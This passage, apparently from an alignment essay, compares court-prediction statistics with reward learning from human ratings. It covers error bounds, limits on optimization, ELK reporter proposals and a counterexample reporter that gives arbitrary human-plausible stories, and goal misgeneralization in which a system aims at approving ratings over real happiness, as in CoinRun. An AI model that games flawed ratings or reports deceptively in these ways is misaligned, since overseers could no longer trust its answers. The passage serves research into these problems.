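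The third approach researchers have used with courts is to bound the error. Fogliato and colleagues could ask how many hidden reoffenders would overturn a finding, because they had a fixed list of defendants and each either reoffended or didn't. With a language model, nobody can list the possible answers, and the bound of 2C is useful only if someone knows the largest error on answers that no rater has seen. Developers can instead limit optimization by keeping λ high, as *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* recommends when the reward may be wrong. In the three-answer example, stopping at the right point gives a better result than either the original model or full optimization. But finding that point requires a measure of true acceptability, which raters can provide only for answers they can judge.

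If raters' errors are as regular and predictable as Yudkowsky says, a statistician could try to model and subtract them, as Mikhaeil and colleagues did with simulated arrests. Developers could learn where raters go wrong from questions that experts can settle, but they would then have to assume that raters err in the same way on questions that nobody can settle. That assumption is as uncertain as the hope that a reporter trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly.

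Eliciting what the model has already worked out is a remedy with no counterpart in courtroom prediction, and so far it is mostly a research problem. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers either vary with the predictor's internal state or are hard to predict, since a human simulator would ignore most of that state. The center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the stories a human would find consistent with the video. Its answers would vary as required without being more honest.

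Tyre asked Wentworth whether a complete solution to this problem would make ratings safe, since raters would then have all the information the AI had. Wentworth said maybe, but he thought that developers with so much access to a system's workings should stop training on ratings and point the system's planning directly at the right concept. He also thought that even all-knowing raters would leave the system's goal uncertain, because a system whose goal was people's happiness would earn the same reward in every training case as one whose goal was ratings that report happiness, just as reaching the coin and running to the right earned the same reward in CoinRun.
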